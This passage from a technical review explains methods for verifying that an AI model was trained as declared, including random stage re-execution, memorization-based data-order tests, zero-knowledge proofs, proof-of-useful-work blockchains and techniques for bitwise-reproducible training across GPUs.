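Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. A layer of 20 units can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. If the resulting sets of weights all lie far apart, at most one is close to the forger's target, and a random seed will almost never lead there. The argument fails for a linear model, which reaches the same weights from every start. Choi and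 colleagues do not establish exactly when it holds.

The developer must have all the data before training begins. If data arrive in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, does not fit the scheme because the data do not exist in advance.

### Testing the data without retraining

The verifier can check the order of the data fairly cheaply because a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization for an example d and weights W as

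M(d, W) = average loss on validation examples − loss on d

They found that M rises most at the first checkpoint after the stage that contains the example, then gradually falls. The verifier therefore samples some of a stage's examples, calculates how much M rose for each during the stage, and compares each rise with the median for examples from the whole run. If the stated order is false, about half of the sample should exceed the median, and the probability that 70 or more out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000. The test needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, since otherwise every stage contains all the data.

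The same measurements put an upper limit on how much of a stage the prover can have skipped. By definition, a tenth of the validation examples have rises in the lowest tenth of the validation range, and skipped examples should behave like validation examples. If only 4% of the stage's examples fall in that lowest tenth, the prover skipped at most about 40% of the stage's examples, because a tenth of 40% is 4%.

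With a sample of 1% of the data, these tests take 1.3% of the computation used for training, but the verifier can only test examples that the prover has declared. Liu and Sharma object that a model can remember all its declared data and still have trained on something else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that tests of a finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute that it trained on a particular record, and concludes that trainers should commit to their data beforehand.

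### Which stages the verifier repeats

The verifier in Proof-of-Training-Data uses tests that need little computation to decide which stages to repeat. It repeats a stage if the upper bound on skipped data is too high, if the validation loss jumps, or if the weights moved much further than in neighbouring stages. If a stage fails the order test, the verifier investigates further or rejects the transcript. It also repeats a few randomly chosen stages, because a prover who added data to every stage would make the weights move further in all of them, and no stage would stand out. Even with the seed fixed, the verifier accepts small differences in the weights, since Choi and colleagues do not assume bitwise reproducibility.

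As with the ranking rule of 2021, the prover can calculate most of these warning signs before submitting. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stages would escape detection. The verifier can catch such a prover only by repeating randomly chosen stages, which takes a large share of the original computation when a run has few stages. Repeating two stages out of 18 finds a single altered one 11% of the time and takes 11% of the original computation. The 1.3% quoted for the tests doesn't include any retraining.

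The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. Memorization was clearer in the larger models and hard to see in the smallest one near the end of training.

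They simulated four kinds of fraud:

| Fraud | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining two runs after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | No memorization of the declared data, although the validation loss looked normal |
| Adding 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, to one stage | A larger change in the weights, confirmed by retraining; the memorization test found nothing |
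| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | A higher limit on skipped data, using 1% of the examples |

These results are encouraging about detecting substantial frauds in language models of that size. They provide little evidence about detecting backdoors that take only a few examples or a small change to the weights, and Choi and colleagues say that their protocol catches neither kind.

Liu and Sharma deal with undeclared data by recording every training step. After each update, their system multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. A change that leaves this fingerprint intact has to affect many weights at once. A second program runs alongside the trainer's and repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The fast version assumes that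 the trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate an obfuscated program, which is a strong assumption when the trainer controls the computer it runs on.

### Repeating declared work under an international agreement

Proof-of-Training-Data can examine only the models that a developer discloses. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 extend the method to everything a data centre does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centre operators keep a register of their chips' activities and that a data centre trusted by both sides repeat part of the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases its framework on accounting for all large-scale computing. If permitted work makes up everything the chips did, they had no time left for secret training.

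Repeating declared work can also make other evidence more precise, such as estimates of hidden computing based on a data centre's electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites work by Kimpson and colleagues in which these estimates become much tighter once the verifier can repeat the work.

An operator could still leave a job off the register. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor then picks hashed records at random, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 draws have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This calculation applies the sampling formula for stages to network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have specified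 the device but not how to repeat the work behind each record. They estimate that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

### Keeping the data and weights secret

Proof-of-Training-Data requires the developer to give the verifier its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues assume the verifier will keep them safe, and suggest later improving the scheme with an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would then see only hashes, and the full files would never leave the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such a cluster might need new hardware or very strict security. Under some agreements, the information would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

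A smaller version of the same idea uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, the client chooses a range of layers and steps, and the trusted hardware repeats that part of the computation. Both sides must trust the hardware's manufacturer, which rival states may refuse to do.

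A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted place, but such proofs are far harder to produce for training than for a single use of a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, keeps changing its own state, and often involves random choices. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a system called zkDL can prove one update in under a second, though that figure is for a network of only 10 million weights. The paper also notes that these proofs can hide the data but usually reveal the training procedure, because the verification program contains it.

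Some proofs with "training" in their name prove a narrower claim. For example, the evaluation proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows the value of a stated objective, such as the loss, for committed weights on public text. An auditor can use it to check how well the weights perform, but not which steps produced them.

### Random checks inside a zero-knowledge proof

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a draft from June, combine zero-knowledge proofs with random checks. They want to prove small samples of the run instead of all of it, and to keep the training procedure secret as well. Before training, the developer publishes

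hash(hash(specification), root(data), root(W₀))

The roots come from Merkle trees. The private specification describes the model's architecture and one complete training step, including the random seeds. The auditor then picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves that it ran one full step on them, starting from W₀. Since the developer could not predict the examples, it must have the data and a working version of the procedure.

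During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step. Devices on the cables between machines also hash the traffic, which makes it harder to invent records for a run that never took place. Once this record is fixed, the auditor reveals which step, which of its intermediate results, and which numbers within that result were randomly chosen. The developer reloads the weights saved for that step, repeats the calculation on its own hardware, and produces a proof that the chosen numbers are correct. The auditor learns little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

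Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that checking 4,605 random entries of an intermediate result leaves a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of them. If only 0.01% of the entries are wrong, the same sample finds one about 37% of the time. Both figures apply to one result in a step that the auditor has already drawn. Checking entries does not change the chance of drawing the right step, so a dishonest step among a million is as hard to find here as in any other scheme.

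The draft connects these checks of saved snapshots with the PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory that lets a few random checks expose a false proof. The theorem depends on writing the proof in a code that spreads any error widely. A training record isn't written in such a code, so a single false step can be its only error. Because neighbouring steps are linked, a forged record must contain a false step somewhere, but the links do not make that step easier to find.

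The snapshots also need a lot of storage. For a model with 405 billion weights, each snapshot takes up 810 GB, so the proposed rolling window of 100 steps takes up 81 TB. Checking an older step requires the developer to have kept every snapshot or to retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training such a model. They estimate that proving one full step would involve about 2.6 × 10¹³ elementary constraints, which would take 1,024 graphics processors about seven hours at the speed they assume. That is roughly 0.07% of the whole run's computing, so proving 50 full steps would add 3.6%. Their own estimate of a fraction of a percent assumes that many checks cover less than a full step.

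Nobody has built this system. The draft states that its target values are "not yet measured", estimates about 36 months to a proof of concept, and lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is building a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, in the arithmetic that graphics processors use. Nobody had demonstrated one for a full language model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues initially aimed for only a million weights. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, are both common in current systems, but the first version of the protocol excludes them.

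### SEDULity: each stage as a lottery ticket

SEDULity instead aims to replace Bitcoin's puzzle with useful training. Cao and colleagues object to having provers race on the same task because with five equally powerful provers, four fifths of the work is redundant, and a prover that is clearly faster than the others nearly always wins. SEDULity randomly assigns each prover its own task and gives the prover a chance to add a block after every stage.

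Before stage s, the prover puts together a candidate block B. It contains the hash of the previous block, the prover's security deposit, which also identifies it, a list of transactions, the hash of the current weights Wₛ₋₁, and the number s. The seed for the stage is then

φₛ = g(hash(B), s)

where g is a fixed public function. The prover trains the stage with this seed and wins the block if

hash(hash(Wₛ), hash(previous block)) < p · 2ᴸ

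L is the length of the hash in bits and p is the chance of winning. With p = 1/10,000, a prover wins once in 10,000 stages on average. A Bitcoin miner can make another attempt by computing one more hash, whereas here each attempt takes a stage of training. Changing a transaction afterwards would change the seed and invalidate the training. The same would happen if a thief put its own deposit into the block.

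### Why blocks and tasks need separate checks

To verify a winning block, every miner on the network first checks that the hash is below the limit, which takes almost no time, and then downloads the data and Wₛ₋₁ and repeats the winning stage. After the prover has finished all stages of the task, a small group of verifiers checks the whole task by repeating random stages, as in the protocol by Zhao and colleagues. If one verifier finds a dishonest stage, the others repeat that stage too, so a majority vote cannot overrule a correct finding.

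If a prover wins a block with an honest stage but cheats in the others, the block remains valid. Cancelling it would be dangerous because later blocks build on it, and the chain's history would then depend on the verdict of a few verifiers. The prover still has a reason to finish the task honestly, since it receives the block reward only after the task passes. The design by Cao and colleagues also allows most checkpoints to be discarded after the task check, because one model per block is enough for a newcomer to recheck the chain years later.

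The separation leaves a gap in the task check. For each stage, the prover uploads Wₛ₋₁, the seed φₛ and the hash of Wₛ, but not the candidate block from which it derived the seed. A verifier can therefore confirm that the stage follows from the seed, but not that the seed came from a block with this prover's identity. Uploading the hash of each candidate block would not be enough, because the verifier also needs to see the deposit inside the block. For stages that win a block, everyone can see the full block and recompute the seed.

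Block checks also slow the honest miners down, while an attacker working on a secret alternative chain can skip them. If blocks appear every t_b seconds on average and a check takes t_v seconds, the chain is safe only while the attacker's share of the computing power is below

(t_b − t_v) / (2t_b − t_v)

The limit is one half if checks are instant. In the main simulation by Cao and colleagues, a block appeared every 17.3 stages and a check took as long as four stages, which lowers the limit to 43%. The delay becomes serious for large models. Downloading the 84 GB checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 11 minutes at one gigabit per second, so keeping the limit at 43% would require at least 48 minutes between blocks.

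### The penalty that makes honesty pay

Cao and colleagues measure a prover's profit per unit of time, so their result also covers a prover with more tasks than hardware. Their theorem states that full honesty pays best if honest work is profitable at all, the verifier checks at least two stages, and the penalty, as a share γ of the task reward, satisfies

γ ≥ (1 − κ)^α / (1 − (1 − κ)^α)

If verifiers recognise every dishonest stage they repeat (κ = 1), no penalty is needed. SEDULity uses flags to keep verifiers working, which lowers κ to 1/2 in the worst case, and the condition becomes γ ≥ 1/(2^α − 1). An invented run then passes five checks with probability 1/32, so a penalty of 1/31 of the reward reduces its average earnings to zero. The proof shows that a prover who does part of the work needs no stronger deterrent.

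With ten checks, a penalty of 0.1% of the reward is enough, whatever the length of the run. At that penalty, the theorem by Zhao and colleagues would require about 1,000 checks when the reward is twice the training cost. The new result is therefore much more useful for systems with small deposits, although it does not apply to races between provers.

The simulations had 1,000 equally powerful miners in groups of 20 provers and five verifiers. Tasks averaged 1,000 stages of four epochs. At the best setting, 86.8% of computation went into new training and the rest into checks and repeated stages. When each of the five verifiers repeated one stage, a penalty of 5% of the reward was enough to make honesty the most profitable strategy, which is consistent with the theorem's minimum of 3.2%.

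These simulations did not involve training a model. The tasks were synthetic, coin tosses decided who won a block, and all miners moved from stage to stage together. The results support the calculations about rewards and delays, but they do not show whether rerunning a real training stage gives the same result. Cao and colleagues assume it will if miners use the same software or compare only the leading digits.

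### Who can influence the seed

| Design | Source of the seed | What the prover can vary | When the prover knows the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Previous block | Nothing, unless it produced that block | When the work is due to start |
| Choi and colleagues | Training data and a 32-bit number | The data, their listed order and the number | Once it has settled the data |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Private specification | The seed itself, until it publishes the hash | Before training |
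| Cao and colleagues | Candidate block and stage number | The transactions in the block | After the previous stage |

A seed from the previous block shows that the run is recent, which matters when a prover is paid for new work. With a seed from the training data, the developer could have trained the model years earlier, but this doesn't matter to a regulator who asks only which data went into it.

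SEDULity reveals each seed as late as possible, because the seed depends on the weights from the previous stage, but it gives the prover a lot of influence over the seed. The prover can try another seed by rearranging the transactions and computing a few hashes. This does not help it win blocks, because every attempt still requires a stage of training. But a prover that wants to sabotage the training can search for an order of the data that suits it, without even the nominal 32-bit limit. Choi and colleagues cite attacks that steer training through the order of the examples alone. SEDULity cannot leave the transactions out of the seed, because including them is how the training protects them from later changes.

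In Proof-of-Training-Data, a regulator could stop the developer from searching for a convenient seed by waiting until the developer has registered the hash of its data, then publishing a random number that must also be used to compute the seed. The developer would then have to contact the regulator before training, which isn't necessary if the seed is computed from the data alone.

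## Getting the same result on different hardware

Two machines that use the same designated seed may still get different results, because they add numbers in a different order and so round differently. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

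Real machines keep more digits, but the last digit is just as unreliable. FP32 stores a number in 32 bits, which gives about seven digits, and FP16 uses 16 bits, which gives about three. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. In FP32 the results are 23.3828144 and 23.3828125, which are neighbouring FP32 numbers. Rounding them to FP16 gives 23.390625 and 23.375, which makes the difference 8,192 times as large. The smaller result was exactly halfway between these two FP16 numbers and was rounded down, while the larger one was just above halfway and was rounded up.

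Later training steps can magnify such a difference further. If two copies of a weight differ by a small amount e, one step changes the difference to

(1 − ηh) · e

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. In the earlier one-weight model, η is 0.5 and h is 1, so each step halves the difference and rounding errors die out. A deep network can also pass through regions where the loss curves downward. With η = 0.1 and h = −0.1, the difference grows by 1% per step. A difference of 0.0000001 then reaches 0.002 after 1,000 steps and 0.3 after 1,500.

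Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, measured the effect in a 4-bit number format, where it is unusually strong. They trained the same 8-billion-weight language model on AMD and Nvidia chips, with the same starting state and batches. The losses already differed at the first step. Over 200 steps on web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%.

### What changes the order

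A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among its many cores and then combines the partial sums. GPUs with different numbers of cores split the sum differently. Software libraries also cause variation because they often contain several versions of an operation and choose one based on the size of the task, the hardware or a quick speed test. Some fast versions let the cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so even the same GPU can give different answers for the same sum.

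Large runs also divide the work among GPUs. Data parallelism gives each GPU part of the batch and adds up the gradients afterward, tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, and context parallelism splits long texts. Rhyner and colleagues explain that changing the number of GPUs in any of these layouts moves the points where the sums are split. The communication library then combines the parts in a way that depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network.

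Even random numbers generated from the same seed can differ between GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues found that five types of Nvidia GPU generated identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961, one older type generated a different list. They solved this by generating long lists in shorter pieces. A protocol that designates a seed therefore also has to specify the generator, including how it fills a long list.

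### A log of rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor, a verifier who repeats the entire run, to get exactly the same weights as the prover while using a different type of GPU. Both parties compute in a higher precision than the model needs, such as 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and round the output of every layer. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails when the two parties' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If they rounded to whole numbers, a prover with 2.4999 would get 2 and an auditor with 2.5001 would get 3.

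The prover therefore logs whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor copies the choice. But copying every choice would cause new errors. If a prover rounds 3.0001 down to 3, an auditor with 2.9999 who also rounds down gets 2. To avoid this, the prover logs a direction only when the value is further than a set threshold from its rounded result, and logs "ignore" otherwise. With a threshold of 0.3, it logs "down" for 2.4999 and "ignore" for 3.0001.

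The right threshold depends on how much results can differ between GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues searched for it separately for each type of layer. The threshold was 0.305 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers for convolutions, which add up many products, and 0.499 for normalisation layers, where the GPUs' results differed less.

### Finding the first disagreement

During training, the prover hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree. If the client later becomes suspicious, an auditor retrains the model from the start, using the prover's random choices and rounding log, and builds a second tree. If the roots of the two trees match, the prover passes.

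If the root hashes differ, the parties work down the tree, always following the leftmost pair of hashes that differs. In the four-stage run described earlier, if the parties agree on W₁ and W₂ but not on W₃ and W₄, their roots differ. One level down, c₁₂ matches but c₃₄ differs, and below c₃₄, c₃ differs, so the runs first diverged in stage 3. For 1,024 checkpoints, this search takes ten rounds. A judge with little computing power can then repeat the disputed stage from W₂, which both sides accept, and see who is right. A prover who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

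If at least one auditor is honest, this procedure exposes any deviation that changes the committed weights, even in a single step, so it provides Byzantine security.

### How well it worked

The experiments covered every pairing of the Nvidia A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. With the rounding log, the prover and auditor obtained identical weights throughout. With rounding but no log, the runs still diverged. Ordinary training with the same software, seed and deterministic settings produced image classifiers with accuracies ranging from 89.9% to 90.7% across the three GPUs.

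| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Full training on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare, one epoch |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the prover | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | About 25 | About 21 |

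The prover's training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the baseline, and the auditor's takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The baseline omits only the rounding and the disk writes, so these ratios may not include the time added by the higher precision. The method is still far faster than cryptographic proof. One training step of another image network, VGG-11, took 22 minutes with a zero-knowledge system and 6 seconds with this method.

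Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that storage is the main weakness. At 96 MB per step, the log for all 100 epochs of ResNet-50 would take up about 7.5 TB. They report that their GPT-2 log is more than 140 times smaller than the 2.78 GB per step that the 2021 protocol would need if it saved the weights at every step. Saving the weights every 140 steps would take about the same space as the log. For ResNet-50, the log for one step is as large as the weights.

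The auditor used at most 0.000009% of the log entries, and with slightly coarser rounding it needed none in these runs. The prover still has to keep them all, because nobody can yet predict which entries will matter.

The log also gives a dishonest prover some freedom, because when a value lies near a boundary, the prover can log either direction and the auditor will follow it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this cannot plant a chosen backdoor, because the data and settings must still be correct and few values are close enough to a boundary. But over the whole ResNet-50 run, 25 borderline values per step add up to about two million choices. Their better argument is that these choices have little effect. Hardware differences moved the weights by a distance of 1.1, while a different data order moved them by 133. A client who accepts any random data order therefore has little reason to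 worry about the log. If a designated seed fixed the order, the log would be one of the few ways left for the prover to influence training.

### Repeating everything or checking at random

An auditor who repeats the whole run does at least as much work as the prover. A client could reduce the average work per run by ordering full audits of only some runs. The table compares this approach with random stage checks for runs of 1,000 stages. The comparison excludes the overhead of rounding and assumes that the verifier recognises every false stage it repeats.

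| | 50 random stages of every run | Every run in full | One run in 20 in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average checking work, as a share of training | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of catching one false stage | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Chance of catching 100 false stages | 99.6% | 100% | 5% |

For the same average work, stage checks are never worse here than occasional full audits, and they are much better against a prover who skips a lot of training. Occasional full audits would also require large deposits. If the reward is twice the training cost and only one run in 20 is audited, a prover who trains nothing still profits more than an honest one unless the penalty exceeds nine times the reward. Full replay makes sense when a single false stage could do serious harm, or when the client has a specific reason for suspicion, though a well-made backdoor may not give the client one.

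The rounding log is hard to combine with stage checks because of its size. One epoch of the ResNet-50 run has 782 steps, so its log takes up 75 GB, while the weights take up about 92 MB. A verifier checking epoch-long stages would download far more log data than weights.

The log is unnecessary when the machines match. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using a 16-bit format and the same environment on both sides. They froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, so the test covers less arithmetic than full training would.

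### Verde: competing provers and a fixed order

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses the same search to settle disputes between two or more provers who have done the same job. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, a company that builds a market for computing on strangers' machines. The client accepts the results if they agree; otherwise, a referee looks for the first difference. The client gets the right result as long as one prover is honest, but has to pay for the training at least twice.

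Hashing the state after every step would be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights. The provers therefore save a limited number of checkpoints and repeat only the disputed part, with checkpoints closer together. In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 intervals per comparison, the first comparison leaves 400 steps in dispute, the second leaves 20 and the third leaves one. The provers repeat 421 steps in total, or about 5% of the run.

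Verde then searches within that step, which is a sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. Each prover hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which the provers disagree. If they accept the same inputs but claim different outputs, the referee repeats the operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Random stage checks could use the same search when a prover contests a verifier's accusation, so a judge would not have to repeat a whole stage.

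Arun and colleagues remove the differences at their source with a library named RepOps, instead of logging rounding decisions. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but always adds the terms of each sum in the same order. In the Verde paper, they object to the rounding log because errors may not stay within the extra digits and because the log is large, at 18 MB per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Srivastava and colleagues actually used the version with 117 million weights, so the log for the larger model would probably be bigger.

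The fixed order takes more time because it leaves some of the GPU idle. Training a language model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, took 126% longer. This version of RepOps worked only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time.

### Runs on many GPUs

Gensyn extended RepOps to a full training run on a cluster. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks. They fixed the order of additions within each GPU and between GPUs. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, including an Apple computer or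 one using an ordinary processor, by computing each of the 48 GPUs' shares of the work in turn.

This reproducibility makes training much slower. Standard PyTorch software trained the same architecture 5.2 times as fast on all 48 GPUs and 6.8 times as fast on eight. These figures exclude hashing the state, which added about six seconds to each step and increased the 48-GPU ratio to 6.7. The team had already switched most matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers to save time, and the model's loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit comparison run.

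Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, which divides the run into about 810 stages. Based on the cluster's usual speed of 28 seconds per step, one H100 would need around 37 hours to repeat a stage. Volunteers choosing stages at random would need about 5,900 checks on average to cover them all. The paper says the audit makes it possible to detect backdoors from undisclosed data, but this applies only to stages that somebody has repeated. The developers chose the seed, 42, themselves, so an audit cannot show whether they tried others first.

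Deterministic training takes far less extra time if the hardware and layout stay the same. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a library for training large models on Nvidia GPUs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. Developers also have reasons besides verification to want determinism. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit for bit to find faults in large training jobs, because loss curves are too noisy to show where a run went wrong. A prover who already trains deterministically can offer exact stage checks with little additional overhead.

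CertiSum makes many sums exact, which avoids the choice between a fixed order and a tolerance. In its 4-bit format, every number is a small integer multiplied by a power of two. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, so a sum of integers that stays below this limit needs no rounding, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This was true of 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs that Rhyner and colleagues examined. Their software identifies the sums that might need rounding and calculates those exactly by slower methods.

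An 8-billion-weight model trained with CertiSum for 200 steps had the same weights and optimizer state on AMD and Nvidia hardware. On AMD hardware, the results also stayed the same when the experimenters switched between one, two and four GPUs and between layouts during the run. In timings on models of up to 14 billion weights, steps took 12–60% longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic for large inputs and up to 77% longer for small ones. These are the most promising results so far for checks between different machines, but they come from short runs on at most four GPUs, and the method depends on low-precision formats like the 4-bit one used here.

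### What an exact comparison requires

The parties first have to agree on the versions of all software libraries, the number format, the random number generator, and which implementation of each operation the libraries use. For repeatable training, vLLM's *Reproducibility* guide, for example, requires users to turn on a deterministic mode, fix the communication algorithm and the matrix library's working memory, and uninstall one attention library.

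The trainer and verifier also need a list of permitted hardware. The simplest list has one GPU type for both sides, since a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee the same results on a different type. A longer list requires software that gives identical bits on every listed machine. Its slower arithmetic must be used for the whole run, not only for the stages the verifier repeats. If deterministic training adds 2% to the GPU time of a run and stage checks add 5%, the total increase is about 7%. At the speeds measured for OPEN-1B, training reproducibly across different hardware takes more GPU time than training the model twice on matching machines, even before any checks. The extra time is worthwhile when many people with different computers need to check the same run.

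Finally, the agreement must specify the parallel layout: how many GPUs take part, how they divide the work, and in what order they combine their results. A verifier with fewer GPUs can still check a stage if its software imitates that layout, as in OPEN-1B, but the check takes correspondingly longer. Before the run starts, both parties should train a short test stage and compare hashes. Otherwise an honest prover may discover a mismatch only when the verifier rejects the finished run.

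A company and its auditor can meet these conditions by renting the same machines, but this is much harder on an open network where participants use whatever GPUs they own. For this reason, *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimised training and instead accepts small differences within limits set from honest runs.

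## Random checks with a measured tolerance: SciCheck and OVIG

A verifier who cannot expect identical bits has to decide how large a difference to accept. Jia and colleagues used a fixed tolerance, and forgers kept their changes just below it. Two systems from 2026, SciCheck and OVIG, measure how much honest repetitions of a stage differ and set the tolerance a chosen factor above that difference. Both also choose which stages to check at random.

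### SciCheck: blueprints and stages of 50 steps

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who build on each other's models. The prover is the scientist who trained the model, and the verifier is a colleague. Researchers rarely know the right settings before trying several, so the prover can experiment first without recording anything. When a configuration looks promising, the prover posts a blueprint to a shared record and then trains the model as specified. The blueprint fixes the data set, architecture, settings and training procedure. The record keeps every blueprint with its verdict, so rejected attempts stay visible.

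In the blueprint, the prover makes the random choices and records them, as in the 2021 protocol, rather than using a designated seed. For each stage of 50 steps, the prover saves the starting weights, the optimizer and data augmentation states, the list of batches, and the final weights. After every epoch, it hashes these records into a Merkle tree and posts the root. Public randomness that appears only afterwards determines which stages the verifier will check, ten in the whole run. The prover keeps the records of those stages and deletes the others.

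The verifier repeats a drawn stage and calculates a normalised error:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w stands for the committed starting weights, w′ for the committed final weights and ŵ for the verifier's own result. The error e is therefore measured as a fraction of the distance the weights should have moved. In the one-weight example, stage 2 should move the weight from 2 to 1.5, a distance of 0.5. A prover who commits to 1.4 is off by 0.1, so e = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A prover who skips the stage and commits to the starting weights again always gets e = 1.

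The verifier sets the tolerance by training its own model under the same blueprint, repeating stages of that run and multiplying the largest error by ten, with a minimum of 0.0001. If the largest error is 0.002, the verifier accepts errors up to 0.02. The rule fails when the largest error exceeds 0.1, because the tolerance is then above 1 and even a skipped stage passes.

### What reported statistics can reveal

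Before repeating any stages, the verifier compares 15 or 16 statistics that the prover reports for every step, such as the loss and the length of the gradient, with those from the verifier's own run. Part of the comparison uses a neural network trained to spot unusual sequences.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both checks on three kinds of small network: one that separated particle-physics signals from background, a convolutional network that told cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that learned to reproduce the handwritten digits it was given. Each came in versions with about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, of which 405 were honest. In the others, the prover flipped the sign of some gradient entries, trained on corrupted examples, or skipped the final training steps and invented the records. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples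 or steps.

The "effective signal" is a good test for sign flips. It is the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average of the squared entries. Flipping signs shrinks the average but leaves the squares unchanged. If the prover flips 10% of the entries, the average falls to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its honest value, and the effective signal falls to 0.8², or 64%. Flipping 30% reduces it to 16%. The verifier rejected runs whose effective signal was below 40% of the verifier's own value, which caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped but few with 10%.

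The statistical tests did not reliably detect invented runs, in which the prover copied the numbers from its last genuine epoch and added a little noise. Nguyen and colleagues tried three detectors, and each rated a random invented run as more suspicious than a random honest one at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On corrupted data, SciCheck's detector reached at least 98% on the same measure in two of the three networks. Changing the threshold would not help, because the prover can report whatever numbers it likes.

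Repeating stages accounted for nearly all of the detection. It caught every run with flipped signs or corrupted data, since those attacks alter every stage. Used alone, it did as well as it did with the statistics for two of the networks, and slightly better for the convolutional network, where the statistics mainly added false alarms.

### Predicted and measured pass rates

The sampling formula derived earlier gives an upper limit on how often an invented run passes ten checks. The measured ranges cover the three kinds of network, and each figure is based on 45 runs.

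| Share of the run invented | Upper limit | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

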